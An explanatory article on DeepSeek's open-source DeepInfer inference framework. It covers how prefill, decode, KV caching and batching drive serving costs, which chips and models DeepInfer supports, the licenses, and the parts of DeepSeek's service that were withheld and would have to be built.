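# DeepInfer: DeepSeek's open-source inference framework and the cost of running AI models

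## What DeepSeek released and what an inference framework does

DeepInfer is the software that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to run its AI models for the public. DeepSeek published it on 20 October 2026 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. DeepInfer is an inference framework, also called an inference engine. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, and the framework schedules users' requests and runs the model on the chips.

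DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and became widely known abroad in early 2025, when it released its R1 model. DeepInfer so far runs only one model, V4.1-Flash, which takes text and images and has 552 billion parameters. DeepSeek launched it on 10 September as the smallest model of a new family (DeepSeek, 2026). The model has open weights, so anyone may download and run its parameters, and the license covers commercial use, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026).

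DeepSeek said on X that it wanted to help others "lower compute costs, reduce energy use, and make AI more affordable", according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Open-Source Tool to Cut AI Operating Costs* (2026). In its Chinese statement, which 杨's *DeepSeek 宣布将内部推理框架 DeepInfer 开源* (2026) summarised the same day, DeepSeek argued that the model sets the limit of what an AI service can do, but that offering the service to a huge public at a reasonable cost also depends on the inference framework, a middle layer that the public has long known little about. DeepSeek promised to add the inference code for its future models and later optimizations to DeepInfer, as TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) also reports. The first large addition, production code for Huawei's Ascend chips, came on 1 December, according to 连's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*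 (2026).

Inference used to attract less attention than training, but that has changed with agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps and call the model at each one. In *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, Wright (2026) links rising inference costs to agents and cites a McKinsey forecast that most data-center computing will go to inference by the end of the decade.

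### One request, from text to tokens and back

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted model to find the bug in a file, and the question and file total 8,000 tokens. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads and writes and that providers bill for. The request arrives as ordinary text in a standard message format, and software has to convert it into a sequence of token numbers, with the same special markers between messages that DeepSeek used in training. A mistake in this conversion may not cause an error message, but the model gets input unlike anything in its training and may answer worse. DeepSeek released its converter, deepseek-recipe, together with DeepInfer. According to the company's account in Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026), the converter follows the same logic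 as DeepSeek's official service so that other hosts' services behave the same way.

The framework queues the request and assigns it to chips. The model then processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, a phase called prefill. It can process all 8,000 tokens together in each layer of the network. Part of each layer is attention, which lets the model use earlier tokens when processing a later one. For every token, attention computes a key, which the model uses to calculate how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which is the content passed on to them. The framework stores the keys and values in memory, in what is called the KV cache. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

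Decode produces the rest of the tokens. Each step puts only the newest token through the network and fetches the keys and values of all earlier tokens from the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire file for every token it writes. A 500-token answer takes about 500 steps, which run in sequence because each token depends on the ones before it. Some systems, including DeepInfer, can produce more than one token per step. The converter turns the tokens back into text as they are produced, so the programmer can read the answer as it is written.

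The programmer's wait, or latency, consists of the time to the first token and then the time between tokens. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) explains that queuing and prefill account for most of the time to the first token. The operator also cares about throughput, the number of tokens that a chip or cluster processes per second, because a chip costs the same per hour however many tokens it produces.

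### Why prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory

*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured prefill and decode on Nvidia's A100 chips. Prefill kept the arithmetic units much busier, while decode used more of the memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to those units.

A small calculation using the figures in *Human-Less LLM Serving* shows why. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each has 14 GB of weights. An A100 can read 2,039 GB per second from its memory and perform at most 312 trillion operations per second. (The A100 is an old chip that DeepInfer does not support, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones.) Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 14 billion in total.

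During decode, a chip serving a single request has to read all 14 GB of weights to produce each token. This takes about 7 milliseconds, which limits the user to about 145 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes only 0.045 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would barely speed up the output.

In prefill, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. For the 8,000-token prompt, the chip can still read each weight once, but it uses that weight 8,000 times. Reading still takes 7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes at least 360. That figure excludes most of the work of attention, which grows with the square of the prompt's length and so becomes substantial in very long prompts.

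Engineers express the same idea with the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to inference. A program's maximum speed on a chip is min(*P*, *B* × *I*), where *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, *B* is its memory bandwidth and *I* is the number of operations the program performs per byte read. On an A100, memory bandwidth is the bottleneck until *I* reaches about 153, and decode for one user performs only about one operation per byte.

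### What batching saves, and what it costs the user

If reading the weights takes up nearly all the time, the obvious remedy is to read them once and use them for many requests. This is batching: the framework advances a whole group of requests by one token in the same step. The KV cache limits the gain, because every request has its own and the chip must read all of them. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) puts the time to decode an answer at

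*y* × (*d* + *eB* + *fBx*)

where *y* is the number of output tokens, *B* the number of requests in the batch and *x* the length of the input. The term *d* is mostly the time to read the weights, which hardly depends on the batch until the arithmetic units are full. The term *fBx* is the time to read the caches, and *eB* covers other work that grows with the number of requests.

Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, needs about 57 kilobytes of cache per token. It has 28 layers, and each layer stores four keys and four values per token, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers. A request with 8,000 tokens therefore needs 0.46 GB of cache. The table below uses these figures to estimate the decode step on one A100. It ignores the *eB* term and assumes that the memory always runs at full speed. The chip's rental price of $2 an hour is an example.

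| Requests in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the chip | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 GB | 7.1 ms | 141 | 141 | $3.94 |
| 32 | 28.7 GB | 14.1 ms | 71 | 2,270 | $0.24 |
| 128 | 72.7 GB | 35.7 ms | 28 | 3,590 | $0.15 |

Increasing the batch from one request to 32 cuts the cost sixteenfold and halves each user's speed, which most users would hardly mind. The trade-off is worse from 32 to 128, where the cost falls by a little over a third and each answer takes two and a half times as long. At 128, the chip reads 73 GB at every step, 59 GB of it from the caches, and its 80 GB of memory is nearly full. Real systems fall short of these numbers, but Wang and colleagues measured the same pattern, in which throughput rises by less and less as the batch grows, while latency keeps increasing.

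Batching helps prefill much less, because the arithmetic units are already busy. At 0.36 seconds each, 32 prompts of 8,000 tokens take about 11.5 seconds of the chip's time. The chip can then write all 32 answers, at 500 tokens each, in 7 seconds. So once an operator batches well, reading the prompts may take more of the chip's time than writing the answers. If all the prompts arrive at once, some users will wait a long time for their first token.

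Agents make this worse, since they send long histories and often get short replies. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's technical report, identifies prefill and the storage and movement of large KV caches as the main obstacle to cheaper deployment, and DeepSeek designed the model to reduce both. V4.1-Flash activates 16 billion parameters for each token it writes but only 8 billion for each prompt token, because most prompt tokens skip most of the computation in the upper half of the network. The part of its KV cache that grows with the length of the text takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what its predecessor needed and a sixty-fourth of what Qwen2.5-7B needs. A million tokens of context take 0.9 GB, plus a small fixed amount, so a given chip has room for far more requests in a batch.

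V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, but only 16 billion are active for each token because the model is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each layer has 384 experts to choose from and uses six per token, plus one more that all tokens share. This saves a great deal of arithmetic, but each of the 384 experts receives only one token in 64 on average. If the tokens spread evenly at random, a batch of 32 leaves about 60% of these experts idle in each layer. Most of the others get a single token, so the chip reads an expert's full weights to use them once. To give each expert 32 tokens on average, the operator needs 2,048 tokens in the same step. The model therefore costs less per token to run when it serves many users at once.

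### Why the same model can cost one company more than another

Besides DeepInfer, V4.1-Flash can run on two other open-source frameworks, vLLM and SGLang. The model's page on Hugging Face, the site where DeepSeek publishes its weights, gives commands for both. Two companies that download the same weights may still have very different costs per token.

Part of the difference comes from traffic. A company with 32 users online cannot fill a batch of 2,048, whatever software it runs, and its chips cost as much at night as during the day. Riley (2026) reports in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* that DeepSeek handles 155 trillion tokens a day on one cluster. Even at that volume, DeepSeek charges half price off-peak to even out demand. The speed a company promises its users also matters. One that guarantees 70 tokens per second has to stop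 at the second row of the table, while a competitor whose customers run jobs overnight can go on to the third.

The rest comes from the chips and from the framework. A framework wastes money if it lets chips idle between steps or recomputes keys and values it could have kept from an earlier request. DeepSeek's prices suggest how much recomputing costs. Franzen reports that the company launched V4.1-Flash at an off-peak rate of $0.15 per million input tokens when the model has to process them afresh, and $0.003, fifty times less, when their results are already in the cache. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), which covers the Ascend release, says that the weights hold the abilities a model gained in training, but that its efficiency, quality of service and cost can vary widely with the hardware and the inference software.

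Prices for V4.1-Flash vary widely even though DeepSeek shared the weights. In October Wright found it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, at $0.12 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's off-peak launch price in September was $0.60. The difference is weak evidence about costs, since a host may sell at a loss to win customers or offer a slower service.

This makes serving software valuable, and Bloomberg notes that AI companies typically guard such production techniques closely. Companies that sell the same open-weight model compete mainly on price, speed and reliability, all of which depend on the framework. A company that sells a closed model has a similar reason for secrecy, because it can keep any saving per token as profit or use it to undercut a rival.

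In April 2025, DeepSeek decided not to publish its full engine, citing practical reasons rather than secrecy. As Riley recounts, the company said that the software had grown out of an early copy of vLLM and depended heavily on DeepSeek's own tools for managing its clusters, and that a small research team could not also maintain a large public project. DeepSeek still cites the dependence on internal systems as its reason for withholding two parts of DeepInfer, the code that manages the KV cache and the code that balances load.

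## Checking whether DeepInfer fits: model, chips and missing parts

It makes sense to check the model and the chips first, because either can rule out DeepInfer before anyone installs it. The parts that DeepSeek withheld matter only to a company that can use the rest.

### The model

At release, DeepInfer ran only V4.1-Flash. Riley reports that it loads version 1017 by default, an update DeepSeek published the weekend before the release. A company that tried the model in September tested different weights and should repeat its tests, which it can do on vLLM or SGLang without installing DeepInfer.

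A company that needs a stronger model has no use for DeepInfer yet. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the model matched leading closed models on several coding and office-work benchmarks in DeepSeek's own evaluation. It fell behind on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, and large closed models understood images better.

Running a Qwen or Kimi model on DeepInfer would require redoing much of the work that went into its kernels, the small programs that run directly on the chip and provide much of an engine's speed. The kernels for V4.1-Flash have to suit an unusual design. Thirty of the model's 40 layers reuse keys and values that an earlier layer computed, along with that layer's choice of which tokens to read. Besides its 552 billion main parameters, the model has another 196 billion, nearly all in lookup tables, and it picks entries from these according to the last two to four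 tokens. DeepSeek merged many operations so that each of the 30 layers needs only 15 kernels in prefill and 11 in decode.

A company with its own fine-tuned version of V4.1-Flash is in a better position, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not its design. It may still lose some speed. DeepInfer uses a small draft model to guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks. DeepSeek kept training the draft model alongside the main one to keep its guesses accurate. If a company fine-tunes the main model without also retraining the draft model, more of the guesses will probably be wrong.

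DeepInfer also doesn't support DeepSeek's older models, including the much larger V4-Pro. DeepSeek is phasing V4-Pro out of its paid service. It has sent requests for that model to V4.1-Flash since 14 September and plans to do so until V4.1-Pro launches. DeepInfer will probably run V4.1-Pro, because DeepSeek has promised inference code for future models. A company that needs a larger model now, or one from another developer, should use vLLM or SGLang.

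### The chips

DeepInfer runs on Nvidia's SM100 chips and on Huawei's Ascend 950. SM100 is Nvidia's code for data-center chips of the Blackwell generation, such as the B200. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 50 graphics cards are also called Blackwell, but their code is SM120 and they cannot run programs compiled for SM100. The B300, a later data-center chip, is SM103. It can run some SM100 programs, depending on how the developer compiled them, so B300 owners would need to test DeepInfer before relying on it.

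The list excludes the whole Hopper generation that came before Blackwell. That rules out the H100 and H200, as well as the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. The list also omits the older A100, AMD's chips and Huawei's earlier Ascend chips.

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), from the organization behind SGLang, notes that H20 chips, which belong to the Hopper generation, are still widely deployed although, unlike Blackwell chips, they cannot do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers. V4.1-Flash stores most of its KV cache in a 4-bit format but converts the numbers back before using them in attention. DeepSeek chose this method partly so that the model would work on many kinds of chip. The obstacle for Hopper owners therefore seems to be DeepInfer's code more than the model.

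The best alternative for H20 owners is probably SGLang. LMSYS used it to run V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on H20 chips. With the weights in an 8-bit format, LMSYS spread the experts over 32 chips for decode. It also tested a version that keeps weights in 4 bits and does the arithmetic in 8, which also worked on 16 chips. V4.1-Flash is about a third of the size of V4-Pro, so memory should not be the problem. But its attention works differently, so H20 owners would have to test how fast SGLang runs it.

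Owners of AMD chips can also use SGLang, though they may have to wait for new models to run well. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that AMD's software did not work well in the first days after V4's launch. AMD's engineers then made V4 more than 100 times faster on SGLang within 26 days. vLLM's *Supported Models* lists V4 as experimental on Huawei's A2 and A3 products, which use earlier Ascend chips.

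### Huawei chips and export controls

Ascend support matters most in China. Caixin Global (2025) reported in February 2025 that US trade restrictions limited Chinese developers to Nvidia's lower-end chips or domestic ones. Under such rules, a Chinese company could own many H20s, which DeepInfer doesn't support, and be barred from buying the Nvidia chips it does support. The Ascend 950 is then the only supported chip the company can buy freely. Export rules change often, so a buyer has to check the current ones.

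Cost is another reason Chinese companies have moved to Huawei. Caixin Global reports that SiliconFlow, a Beijing company that hosts models for others, ran DeepSeek's V2 model on Nvidia's H100 and later switched to Huawei's Ascend chips to save money.

Outside China, the Ascend option carries a legal risk. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could breach American export rules. The 950 is newer, but a company that does business in the United States should get legal advice before building a service on it.

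DeepInfer also supported Nvidia chips better than Huawei chips at release. DeepSeek ran all its published benchmarks on Nvidia hardware, and two features that keep outputs identical from run to run work only on Nvidia chips, according to Riley. Any test of DeepInfer on a Huawei chip from before the December update is worth repeating.

### What a live service needs and DeepInfer lacks

The published code does offline inference, as 郑佳美 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！* The operator gives the engine a set of prompts and collects the answers when they are ready. This is enough to label a million documents overnight, test a model or write training data for another one. The engine can also force answers into a required format, such as a form with fixed fields, which helps with bulk work.

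In a live service, requests arrive at any moment, users watch the answers appear, and the same conversation is sent again and again with a little more text each time. DeepSeek's own service has three further parts to handle these conditions, and a company that wants to sell access to the model has to build or find replacements for them.

One missing part is the storage of KV caches between requests. DeepInfer keeps a cache in the chip's memory while it works on a request, but DeepSeek withheld the system that saves the cache afterward and finds it again when a later prompt starts with the same text. In DeepSeek's service, a separate storage cluster keeps most of this data for at least three days.

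The lack of such storage matters most for agents. Suppose an agent calls the model 50 times and each call adds 1,000 tokens to its history. If the operator stores nothing, the chips have to process 1,275,000 prompt tokens in total. If it stores everything, they process 50,000, about 25 times fewer. A company whose prompts have little text in common loses almost nothing without the storage.

DeepInfer also leaves operators to put prefill and decode on separate machines themselves. When the same chips do both, a new prompt can delay everyone else's answer. On the A100 in the earlier example, prefill for an 8,000-token prompt takes at least 0.36 seconds. If that chip is also writing answers for 32 users, at 14 milliseconds per token, all 32 answers pause for the time needed to write 25 tokens. An engine can split the prompt into pieces and process them between decode steps, which replaces the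 pause with a longer period of slower output.

Running the two phases on separate machines avoids the conflict. One group runs prefill and sends the finished KV cache to another, which generates the answer. DeepSeek does this, with a third group for image processing, so it can resize each group as traffic changes. Riley reports that, according to the README (the introductory file in DeepInfer's repository), most of the engine work for the split is already in place. The operator still has to move caches between machines and decide how many machines each phase gets.

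V4.1-Flash makes it fairly easy to transfer the cache from the prefill chips to the decode chips, since the cache for an 8,000-token prompt takes only about 7 MB plus a small fixed amount. The engine can also run both phases on the same chips, but DeepSeek's smallest efficient deployment separates them, with 64 chips for prefill and 64 for decode.

The last missing part is load balancing between replicas, which are complete copies of the model on separate groups of chips. DeepSeek did publish the code that balances work between experts within one replica. A service with several replicas has to choose one for each request. The least busy replica may not answer soonest, because another may still have the conversation's recent data in memory. But if the operator always chooses the replica with the data, popular conversations may overload it. A company with one replica does not have this problem,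 and many newcomers may never need a second.

### Why the parts are missing

DeepSeek says it held the code back because the code depends on its internal systems. That is plausible, especially for the cache, since software written for one company's storage cluster may be of little use on another's. DeepSeek would also have a commercial reason to hold the code back, because reusing caches saves a lot when the customers are agents.

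But DeepSeek has been fairly open about the methods. Its article on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, explains how both systems work, and the technical report for V4.1-Flash describes which data the service stores, where and for how long. This openness suggests that secrecy isn't DeepSeek's main aim. Competent engineers could build their own versions from these descriptions, although that may take months and a small company may not have the people.

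The largest operators may have another option. When DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash, it invited anyone planning a deployment with 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch, but it did not say what it would offer them.

On 29 October, nine days after the release, 郑佳美 said the cache storage and the balancing between replicas were still not fully public. DeepSeek has not ruled out publishing these parts, so a company should check the repository again before paying engineers to write replacements.

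### Whether DeepInfer is "fully" open source

In an announcement quoted by Global Times, DeepSeek referred to "fully open-sourced models, operator libraries, and inference frameworks". (Operator libraries are collections of kernels.) The Chinese press used similar words. 卜淑情 (2026) headlined an article *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* ("DeepSeek fully open-sources its inference framework"), but noted near the end that some of the code is missing.

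"Open-source inference framework" is a fair description of the engine, since the license does not reserve any use for DeepSeek, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean the whole system behind DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek's figure of 155 trillion tokens a day comes from a cluster that also has stored caches, separate machines for prefill and decode, and balanced replicas. A newcomer who installs DeepInfer on the same chips should expect lower throughput per chip, and the gap will be largest for agents.

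"Fully open-sourced" also overstates how open the model is. DeepSeek published the weights and a technical report, but not the 45 trillion tokens of training data. Outsiders can therefore run and modify V4.1-Flash, but they cannot retrain it from scratch.

### What the two licenses allow

Under Apache 2.0, a company can build DeepInfer into a closed-source product. If it distributes the code, it must include the license, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files it has changed. These duties don't apply to a company that runs DeepInfer on its own servers and sells only access to the model, because it isn't distributing the code. It can also keep its improvements private.

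Apache 2.0 also contains a patent grant. Some software licenses permit copying the code but do not mention patents, so the author could later sue users for applying a patented method. Under Apache 2.0, DeepSeek and everyone else who contributes code to DeepInfer give users a free license to any of their patents that the contributed code would infringe. A user who files a lawsuit claiming that DeepInfer infringes a patent loses this license.

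The Apache 2.0 patent grant does not cover patents that belong to companies that contributed nothing. It also applies only to the published code, which does not include DeepSeek's cache storage and replica balancing. If DeepSeek has patents on those methods, a company that rebuilds them from the Zhihu article cannot count on Apache 2.0 for protection.

Franzen reports that the model weights are released under the MIT license. This license is much shorter than Apache 2.0 and about as permissive. Anyone who redistributes the weights must keep the copyright notice and the license text, but need not mark changes. The MIT license does not mention patents, and lawyers disagree about whether its broad permission implies a patent license.

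Both licenses exclude any warranty, so if DeepInfer crashes or the model gives a customer a harmful answer, the company that runs the service generally has no claim against DeepSeek.

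## Filling the gaps with DeepSeek's earlier releases

DeepSeek began publishing pieces of its serving system in February 2025, 20 months before it published DeepInfer. Most of those pieces do jobs that DeepInfer already does. Only the file system 3FS supplies part of what a company would otherwise have to write itself to offer V4.1-Flash through DeepInfer.

A fourth gap is the API server, the program that receives requests over the network and sends back answers. In *DeepInfer* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch users' forum, 박정환 went through the repository and found none. The only entry point is a script for offline use. The repository has a small web interface, but it is for measuring performance and is off by default.

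| Release | Date | What it does | In DeepInfer? | Missing part it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashMLA | 24 February 2025 | Computes attention | Yes | None |
| DeepEP | 25 February 2025 | Moves data between chips that hold different experts | Yes | None |
| DeepGEMM | 26 February 2025 | Multiplies matrices in low precision | Yes | None |
| DualPipe | 27 February 2025 | Schedules training over many chips | No | None |
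| 3FS | 28 February 2025 | Stores files across many servers | No | Cache storage, in part |
| TileLang and five libraries for Ascend | 30 September 2026 | Write and run kernels on Huawei chips | Probably | None |

### Open Source Week

During its Open Source Week in late February 2025, DeepSeek released a project on each of five days. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) describes the projects as building blocks of the company's online service, "documented, deployed, and battle-tested in production".

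FlashMLA is a kernel that computes attention. DeepSeek wrote the first version for Hopper chips and multi-head latent attention, a design in which the model stores one short vector per token instead of full keys and values. Memory bandwidth limits decode, so a good kernel keeps the memory running at full speed. The H800's memory delivers at most 3,350 GB per second, and FlashMLA reached up to 3,000, about 90% of that limit, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum. A better kernel could gain little more on that chip, so further savings have to come from reading less data.

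FlashMLA reads a KV cache but cannot store one between requests. The keys and values must already be in the chip's memory, so FlashMLA doesn't help an operator reuse the cache from a conversation the day before.

DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, the operation that makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model. Its original version works on 8-bit numbers, half the size of the two-byte numbers in the earlier examples. The 7-billion-parameter model would have 7 GB of weights instead of 14, so the chip could read them in half the time at each decode step. Eight bits cannot represent very large and very small values equally well, so DeepGEMM uses a separate scale factor for each small block of numbers. It compiles its kernels at run time to suit the matrices being multiplied.

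DeepEP carries data between the chips that run a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture-of-experts layer, if a token's six experts are on different chips, DeepEP sends the token's data to those chips and collects the results. This communication occupies some of each chip's processing units, which then can't do arithmetic. Version 2, which DeepSeek released shortly before V4, uses a quarter as many of these units and has up to 1.3 times the peak speed, according to Machine Heart's *DeepSeek Unveils Tile Kernels and DeepEP V2*.

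DeepEP handles traffic in which every chip exchanges small pieces of data with many others at once. A KV cache goes from the prefill machine that processed the prompt to the decode machine that will generate the answer, so sending it requires another tool.

DeepInfer includes DeepSeek's kernel libraries as submodules, which are links to fixed versions of separate projects. 박정환 counts FlashMLA, DeepGEMM and DeepEP among these libraries. When DeepSeek improves a library, DeepInfer users get the improvement only after someone updates the link.

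A company can use these libraries without DeepInfer. SGLang used all three when it added support for V4, as LMSYS (2026) explained in April. The libraries also work on chips that DeepInfer doesn't support, since DeepSeek first wrote FlashMLA and DeepGEMM for Hopper. This probably helped vLLM's developers, who list the H100 and H200 as verified for V4.1-Flash.

DualPipe is of no use for inference because it relies on the backward pass, the step in training that works out how to change each weight. It splits a model's layers over many chips, feeds in data from both ends, and interleaves the forward and backward passes so that chips can calculate while other data is in transit. DeepSeek released EPLB on the same day. This program balances the experts' work within one replica, but DeepInfer already does that.

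### 3FS and the missing cache storage

3FS, short for Fire-Flyer File System, combines the solid-state drives of many servers into one store that every machine in a cluster can read. In its 2025 index, DeepSeek reported that 180 storage servers together delivered 6.6 TiB per second, and that one machine fetching KV caches could read more than 40 GiB per second at peak. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB, and a TiB about 10% more than a TB.) At 40 GiB per second, the cache for a million tokens of V4.1-Flash would arrive in about 0.02 seconds. 卜淑情 reports that DeepSeek's own service keeps most of its cache data on 3FS, so the software can handle heavy use.

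But a file system only stores and returns files. An operator also needs the management software that DeepSeek withheld. This software has to find the saved cache that matches a new prompt, copy it to the right chip before prefill begins, and delete old caches when space runs out. It must also discard every cache when the weights change, because keys and values from the September version of V4.1-Flash would be wrong for version 1017.

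Many newcomers could do without 3FS. An agent's history of 50,000 tokens takes about 45 MB in V4.1-Flash, plus the small fixed amount, so a server with 1 TB of ordinary memory could hold about 20,000 such histories. 3FS becomes useful when the caches no longer fit on the machines that run the model, or when any machine must be able to continue any conversation. It requires storage servers and a fast network. A company with one or two replicas should probably write the management code first and keep the caches in memory.

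Another option is to rent the storage. *PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache service that Alibaba Cloud already sells. The service uses memory for speed and cheaper disk storage for capacity, and keeps matching portions of the two on the same virtual machine to avoid network traffic. It cut the time to the first token by up to 80%. A small library connects it to engines such as vLLM and SGLang, but a DeepInfer user would probably have to write the connection.

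### TileLang and the tools for Huawei chips

Three weeks before DeepInfer, DeepSeek released its kernel tools for Huawei's Ascend 950. They consist of Ascend versions of five libraries and a compiler for TileLang, a language for writing kernels. DeepGEMM, DeepEP and FlashMLA have the same roles as on Nvidia chips. TileKernels does routine calculations and moves data within memory. DeepSelect picks items out of large sets of data, which is probably useful for sparse attention, where the model reads only selected earlier tokens. 杨 reports that DeepSeek said each component has a counterpart among its earlier releases for Nvidia.

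A team at Peking University built TileLang on Apache TVM, an open-source compiler, according to 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*. DeepSeek has used TileLang for most of the kernels in training the V4 models. The programmer divides a large calculation into blocks, or tiles, and specifies where each block's data should go. The compiler then arranges the data transfers and synchronizes the chip's processing units.

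Tiles matter because memory bandwidth is limited. Suppose a kernel multiplies two large matrices of two-byte numbers. If it fetches both inputs again for every multiplication, it reads four bytes to do one multiplication and one addition, which is half an operation per byte. If it instead loads blocks of 128 by 128 numbers into the chip's fast internal memory and reuses them, it does 64 operations per byte. Programmers have long done this by hand in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. According to 雷峰网, a fast matrix multiplication usually takes more than 500 lines in CUDA and about 30 in TileLang.

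雷峰网 also exaggerates when it says that one set of TileLang code can run on every chip. The compiler has a separate module for each kind of chip, and their quality varies. Nvidia chips have the most complete support. AMD, Apple and Ascend 950 chips are officially supported, while support for ordinary processors is still experimental. Even when the same code runs on two chips, the best tile size may differ. DeepSeek is more careful, saying that each TileLang kernel it uses in training has a "corresponding" fast implementation on Ascend, which may mean that engineers had to rework some of them.

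龙 reports in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限* that DeepSeek wants AI chip software that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, and considers a general, simple and fast programming language the first step. DeepSeek said that the Ascend libraries came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests. This is encouraging for anyone who already owns Ascend chips, but it doesn't show whether an Ascend chip is as fast as an Nvidia one, because the two have different limits.

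The September release made it possible to run DeepInfer on Ascend, but it doesn't provide any of the parts that a live service still needs. In theory, an AMD owner could use TileLang to port DeepInfer to AMD chips, but that would be a large project because much of FlashMLA, DeepGEMM and DeepEP is written for Nvidia chips. AMD owners can already run SGLang instead.

### Why DeepSeek published parts before the engine

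In April 2025, a few weeks after Open Source Week, DeepSeek explained why it was withholding the full engine in *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine*. It planned instead to turn reusable features into separate libraries and share its improvements with existing projects. It also promised to work with other developers before each model launch so that their engines could run the model well from the first day.

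One reason was that the engine began as a copy of vLLM. Over more than a year of separate development, DeepSeek had adapted the code so heavily to its own models that others would have found it hard to extend. DeepInfer doesn't solve this problem. According to 박정환, DeepSeek acknowledges in the repository that DeepInfer began mainly from vLLM and borrowed ideas from SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. The engine still runs only one model, but DeepSeek seems to have decided that it was worth publishing anyway.

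In 2025 DeepSeek also cited the engine's dependence on internal systems as a reason to withhold all of it. In 2026 it gave this reason only for withholding cache management and load balancing, so its engineers had presumably separated the rest of the engine from those systems by then. This makes the explanation more believable, because DeepSeek could easily have used it again to keep the whole engine private. A member of the Open Source Initiative's forum described the problem in 2025, writing that groups that work in private and publish at the end always struggle to make their code useful to others.

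The remaining reason was the burden of maintenance on a small team. The December update for Ascend is an early sign that DeepSeek will keep its promise to continue developing DeepInfer. But the promise doesn't cover fixing other people's problems, reviewing their code or supporting an old model after DeepSeek's own service has switched to a newer one. DeepSeek has also kept the project small by supporting only one model and two families of chips.

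DeepSeek has a strong interest in maintaining the Ascend code. It has ordered at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for $2.56 billion, mainly for inference, according to a Bloomberg report that 雷峰网 cites. Owners of Nvidia chips have less long-term assurance, because DeepSeek may put less work into the Nvidia version if it one day moves most of its service to Huawei chips.

DeepSeek has mostly kept its promise to help other engines. LMSYS had V4 running on SGLang on launch day. But in September, according to SGLang's *DeepSeek V4.1*, no regular release could run V4.1-Flash yet, and SGLang offered a preview version instead.

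### What an operator still has to build

The API server is probably the easiest part to add. 郑佳美 explains that requests can join or leave DeepInfer's batches while the engine is running, so the scheduler can already handle a changing set of users. deepseek-recipe can convert the message formats, but an engineer would still have to write the program that accepts connections, passes requests to the engine, sends each answer as it is generated and stops work when a user disconnects.

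DeepSeek's earlier releases include no tool for moving caches from prefill machines to decode machines. Other open-source projects do, such as Mooncake, which the Chinese company Moonshot developed with Tsinghua University, and Nvidia's NIXL. Both work with vLLM and SGLang, but someone would have to adapt them to DeepInfer's cache layout. A company that uses both Nvidia and Ascend chips may have to do this work twice, because the chips' communication software differs in interface, speed and fault handling, according to 雷峰网. A company with steady traffic could set the number of prefill and decode machines by hand.

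To balance requests between replicas, an operator could use SGLang's router, which records which prompts it sent to each replica and uses this to estimate what each one has in its cache. The router doesn't need access to the engine's internals, so in principle it could work with DeepInfer once DeepInfer has an API server.

The cache storage will probably take the most work, even with 3FS or a rented service underneath. The management code has to copy data in and out of the chip's memory while the engine is using that memory for other requests. An error could cause the model to answer one customer using another customer's cached text.

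A company that borrows all these parts from projects around SGLang could run SGLang instead. 박정환 recommends SGLang or vLLM to any team that needs to serve V4.1-Flash through an API now. Building around DeepInfer makes sense only if it is faster and the company is large enough to benefit. Suppose 128 chips cost $4 each per hour, or about $4.5 million a year, and three engineers spend half a year on the missing parts, at a cost of $375,000. If DeepInfer does the same work with 5% fewer chip hours, the company saves about $224,000 a year and recovers the engineering cost in 20 months, not counting maintenance. With ten times as many chips, it recovers the cost in two months.

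## Dividing the work among chips

Anyone who runs V4.1-Flash on a cluster has to decide whether prefill and decode share chips, and how many chips to spread the experts over. DeepSeek separates the two phases and spreads the experts over far more chips in decode. 卜淑情 reports that DeepSeek runs prefill on ordinary machines with eight chips each, and decode on supernodes of 64 to 128 chips. A supernode connects many chips with links about as fast as those inside a single machine.

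### Separating prefill from decode

When the two phases share chips, the pauses can be much longer than the 0.36 seconds in the earlier A100 example. A prompt of several hundred thousand tokens can freeze dozens of users' answers for several seconds, according to 凤凰网's *高端GPU一卡难求！清华团队联手国产芯破局，推理性能暴涨3倍* (2026).

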